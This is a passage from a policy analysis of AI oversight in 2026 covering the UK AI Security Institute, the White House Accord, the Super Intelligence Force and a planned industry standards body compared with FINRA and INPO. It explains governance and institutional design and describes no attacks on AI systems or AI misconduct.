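The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, supports establishing AISI in statute and giving it operational freedom, but not enforcement powers. It warns that the government also promised independence to another advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government never granted it, and the centre became less effective as a result.

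ControlAI wants to turn AISI into a regulator. Its British plan has the same kinds of licence as its American one. A security board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. But the plan has no rules on who could dismiss the board's members or how the regulator would be funded, and it would keep the regulator under the science department. A minister who wanted a launch to go ahead could therefore have a lot of influence over the decision.

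ControlAI also drafted a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Its second reading was due on 13 November. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and this one lacked government support. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has separately called for an AI bill.

The government has so far preferred smaller steps. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said ministers would consider changing a cybersecurity bill so that organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory powers, timetable or duties on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the reporting rule might apply only to operators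 of essential services that suffer an incident, not to AI companies.

### Would enforcement powers end cooperation?

The Tony Blair Institute argues that AISI would lose the industry's trust if it became a regulator. Developers now get free tests from skilled people, and an embarrassing finding usually leads to a fix. If the same finding could lead to a fine, a developer might offer less access, answer questions through lawyers and stop volunteering its own doubts about a model. AISI would then learn of fewer breaches, even though it would have more power to punish them.

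This is a serious worry for Britain, which has limited leverage. The largest developers are American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British regulator could threaten to keep a model off the British market, but a developer might accept that for a few months. The regulator could not easily compel a company in California to hand over an unreleased model, especially if the White House objected.

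Experience in the EU suggests that fears of AISI losing access to developers if it gained legal powers are overstated. Most leading developers signed the EU's Code of Practice even though the Commission can fine them, and they agreed to show the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks. Britain could not count on the same response, because the EU is a much larger market. But AISI's lack of powers did not protect its access in September 2026, when the American government was the obstacle.

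Britain could keep AISI as a testing body and give enforcement to another body. It already divides oversight of health data this way. The National Data Guardian advises on the use of patients' data, while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law. Developers would still know that AISI's findings might reach the enforcer, so they would probably become somewhat more guarded. The law could limit this by letting AISI keep minor flaws confidential while a developer fixes them, but requiring it to report breaches of safety commitments. The law could also require developers to give AISI access to a model before selling it in Britain, so AISI would no longer depend entirely on their goodwill.

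## The White House Accord and the industry's planned standards body

Apart from what state laws require, most safety commitments by American developers are still voluntary, and developers have a mixed record of keeping earlier ones. Six companies signed a new set at the White House in September 2026, and three of them are preparing a standards body that would define what such commitments mean in practice.

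### How developers kept earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including commitments on outside testing, protecting model weights from theft and safety reporting. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 per cent of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

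The companies met 53 per cent of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had had the least time to meet them, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

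These scores measure disclosure more than compliance. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it scored zero. A company could also earn a point for one helpful step even if it did other things that worked against the commitment. Some commitments made little sense for companies that train few models of their own. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* pointed out that the companies might have done much of what they pledged anyway. When FedScoop asked the 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their promises under the next president, only some said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

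The next round of commitments came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four companies already had safety frameworks, and 13 more promised to write one by February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By December 2025, only 12 companies in total had one, so several seem to have still lacked a framework ten months after the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Many companies wrote only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and some frameworks had become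 weaker over time without a clear explanation. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which argues for stricter risk management, and they set a demanding standard for a young field. They graded what companies had promised, so a developer could score well and then fail to keep its commitments.

Two months later, in February 2026, the highest scorer, Anthropic, withdrew its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that under its rewritten framework, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that a developer that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. That argument is reasonable, but it applies to almost any promise a company makes by itself that puts it at a disadvantage, which is a reason to want a rule that binds all companies.

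In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six governments signed a "Paris call" in which the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the call.

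### What the Accord asks of developers

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four layers of control, under which each company will:

- monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
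- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to receive both sets of findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord has no legal force and no penalties, although its text says lawmakers may one day turn the steps into law. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an independent audit might still face a deception case from the FTC.

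The auditor is the weakest part of the Accord. Mondaq notes that the Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and no requirement to publish their findings. The government neither chooses nor approves them. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assessments, adds that an auditor might have helped to design the controls it is checking, or might accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm would gain from stricter qualifications, but the lack of rules is clear from the Accord's text.

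In the biological weapons example, an auditor under the Accord would report the test result to a committee of the developer's directors. This is better than reporting to the manager who wants the launch, because the committee can overrule management. But nobody outside the company would have to be told, and the Accord does not require the committee to delay the release.

### The Super Intelligence Force

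On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and recommend how to oversee AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. As chair of the SEC in 2017, he replaced every member of the US audit oversight board. The force's members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies (Fortune (2026), *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

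The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which are due in February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force began by telling developers to report incidents. Clayton said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that the Force was considering compulsory reporting. According to MeriTalk, he gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests.

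A presidential task force cannot fine a developer, but its members have influence over departments that can hurt developers, and the export controls on Anthropic in June showed how quickly the administration can act. Developers therefore have some reason to comply with the Accord, but that reason would disappear if the president lost interest in it. Nothing protects the Force's members from dismissal if they press the companies harder than the president wants.

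### The deadlines of December

Reuters reported that the Force's members met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates (*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, carried by CNA).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will put the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim for the board committee to have met to review compliance |

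The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before settling the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. An auditor could help write those standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

Reuters' story does not name an auditor for any of the six companies. Some of them may not need a new one. The Accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so OpenAI could argue that one of its four embedded assessors qualifies, and Anthropic could say the same of Faculty. The Accord gives nobody the authority to settle disputes such as whether a six-week study of a few approved questions would count.

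### From Hassabis's proposal to a standards authority

A standards body could settle such disputes. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed one on 14 July 2026, a month after the government forced Anthropic to switch off two models. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, wherever it was made. Independent technical experts would hold a majority of the board's seats, and the rest would go to people from industry, government and the open-source community, according to TechCentral.

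Hassabis wrote that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the federal communications regulator, warned that a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion". Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and said he would spend more time on policy (The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026)).

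Three days after Hassabis's article, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Bessent had helped develop. Under the Treasury's plan, the body would report to a Treasury official (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). A draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, which 李 attributes to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry first. Because Bessent sits on the Force, the idea could return in its February recommendations.

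The three companies carried on without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Almost everything else known about the plan comes from people who spoke anonymously to the technology news site The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies hoped to start the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan repeated the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) but had not verified it.

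According to that account, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set guidelines for reporting incidents, define what developers' voluntary commitments mean in practice, and decide who qualifies as an auditor. It might also test models itself. These functions would fill several of the Accord's gaps. However, SAFA's power to punish a member is still undefined, and the published accounts give no budget, fee formula or rule for choosing its board.

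The names under discussion show how small the field is. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists two former White House advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible chief executives, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as a possible chair. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both are experts, but Barnes would be advising on the qualifications her own organisation has to meet, and Christiano on the rules for OpenAI. According to 李, the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

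Membership is undecided too. Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Stigler's argument about barriers to entry gives this worry some support.

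### How FINRA works

Hassabis and the three companies all took as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, but the law gives it a great deal of help:

- Membership: federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business.
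- Money: firms pay according to their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA files its fees with the SEC, which can suspend a change.
- Punishment: FINRA can fine or expel firms and ban individuals. Its largest penalty included a 57 million dollar fine on the trading app Robinhood in 2021. It does not rely on fines for its ordinary running costs, which limits the temptation to punish firms for the money.
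- Board: governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it.
- Supervision: the SEC approves FINRA's main rules, inspects it, and hears appeals against its punishments. It can also remove a FINRA director for abusing the post or for failing to enforce the rules without good reason.

The evidence on how well this works is unfavourable. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, examined the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of these found another in the industry within a year. FINRA could have barred more of them. Some of the records are settled, unproven complaints. The study also cannot show whether a government agency would do better, because no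 comparable group of brokers works without FINRA. It was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, and no one publishes such records for AI developers.

FINRA also missed the largest investment fraud in history, run by Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage it oversaw. Madoff had once been a leading figure in the industry's self-regulation. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite several investigations and a detailed warning, so public control did not guarantee detection either.

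FINRA's powers are being challenged in court. In 2023 it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, through a fast-track proceeding. Alpine argued that FINRA, a private body, was using government power without government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but it let the hearing go ahead. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

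Under the Alpine case, a private organisation that can keep an AI model off the market would need a government agency above it with the final say, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can probably dismiss the people who run that agency. SAFA avoids this problem by having no government supervisor, but without one it cannot make anyone join.

### Why nuclear operators obey their own institute

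The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has managed without legal powers. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, and they pay for it. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. The companies' chief executives hear one another's results at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing.

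Insurance and federal law add financial pressure to the embarrassment. The mutual insurer that covers damage to American nuclear plants requires operators to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. If an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own cover, federal law requires every operator to contribute, if necessary more than $100 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their reactors.

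The power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to shut plants gives force to INPO's criticism. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its management was failing, and this time the company's chairman and its president soon left.

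American reactors became more reliable under this system. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Both bodies missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where by 2002 acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid down to a thin inner lining.

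### What the AI plan lacks

| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why companies join | The law requires it | Their insurer requires it, and rivals expect it | Their own choice |
| Government body behind it | SEC | NRC | None |
| Worst consequence for a member | Expulsion from the business | Higher premiums, pressure from other operators, a visit from the NRC | Not set out |
| Members pay for one another's failures | Hardly | Yes, by law | No |

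SAFA would start without any of the supports that make the other two bodies work. The support in the last row may be the hardest to copy. AI developers do share a reputation, since an accident at one would probably bring stricter rules for all. But they also compete for the same customers, so one developer can gain business when a rival is disgraced. When INPO began, most electricity companies had a regional monopoly and lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor safely. AI companies that agree on release dates or tests could also break competition law, though a government supervisor would reduce that risk.

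Some of these supports could come from outside. California or Illinois could make SAFA's standards a minimum for safety frameworks, which would give an attorney general a definite standard to enforce. Insurers could require a SAFA assessment before covering a developer against lawsuits, although they have few past losses on which to base premiums. Large customers could require SAFA membership in their contracts. Any of these would make it harder for a developer to leave SAFA, which matters because Anthropic has already shown that a developer will withdraw a promise when its rivals do not take on the same burden.

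### Who should write the standards?

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks a private board is now a better choice than a federal agency. After *Slaughter*, he argues, every new AI regulator would answer to an official the president can fire. He thinks developers already have most of the internal procedures they need. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But he says developers lack an external written standard and auditors to check them against it.

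Gadinis takes his model from accounting. The profession set up an international committee in 1973 to write rules for company accounts, and ran it like a club for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. From 2001 the members of its board worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. A group of securities regulators later gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no power over its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

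This is a promising design, but it depends on the state more than Gadinis's account suggests. Companies follow accounting standards because the law requires them to, and in the United States the SEC punishes those that don't. The American standards board, which Gadinis also praises, has drawn most of its money since 2002 from a compulsory fee on listed companies. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In 1994 it dropped a plan to make companies count share options as a cost, after heavy lobbying and a hostile Senate vote, and it did not impose the rule until 2004.

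A president could put similar pressure on a private AI board by threatening to withdraw recognition of its standards. But withdrawing recognition would be harder to do quietly than replacing the head of an agency. So Gadinis is probably right about who should write the standards, though his plan still needs someone with legal power to enforce them.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, worry more about the companies than about the president. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they accept that a body like FINRA could work, but want to divide its tasks. They would not let AI companies fund decisions about what counts as "safe" or "tested". Developers would instead pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests. They cite the credit rating agencies as a warning.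 They also doubt that a majority of outsiders on the board is enough, since public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

They would also have a developer commit several years of funding and access to its unreleased models in a single agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Voluntary testing lacks this protection, as the British institute discovered in September. Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model.

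They name no source for the neutral money. A yearly grant from Congress would expose the standards to the kind of pressure that has silenced the federal testing centre, and donors have views of their own. But writing standards is much cheaper than testing models. Forty experts at 500,000 dollars each would cost 20 million dollars a year, which an endowment of 500 million could provide at a return of 4 per cent. Developers could give that sum in one irrevocable payment, which would leave them no later payments to withhold. The strict rule proposed by Nguyen and colleagues would forbid even this. Their caution would be justified if the donors also chose the first trustees, so someone else would have to make those appointments.
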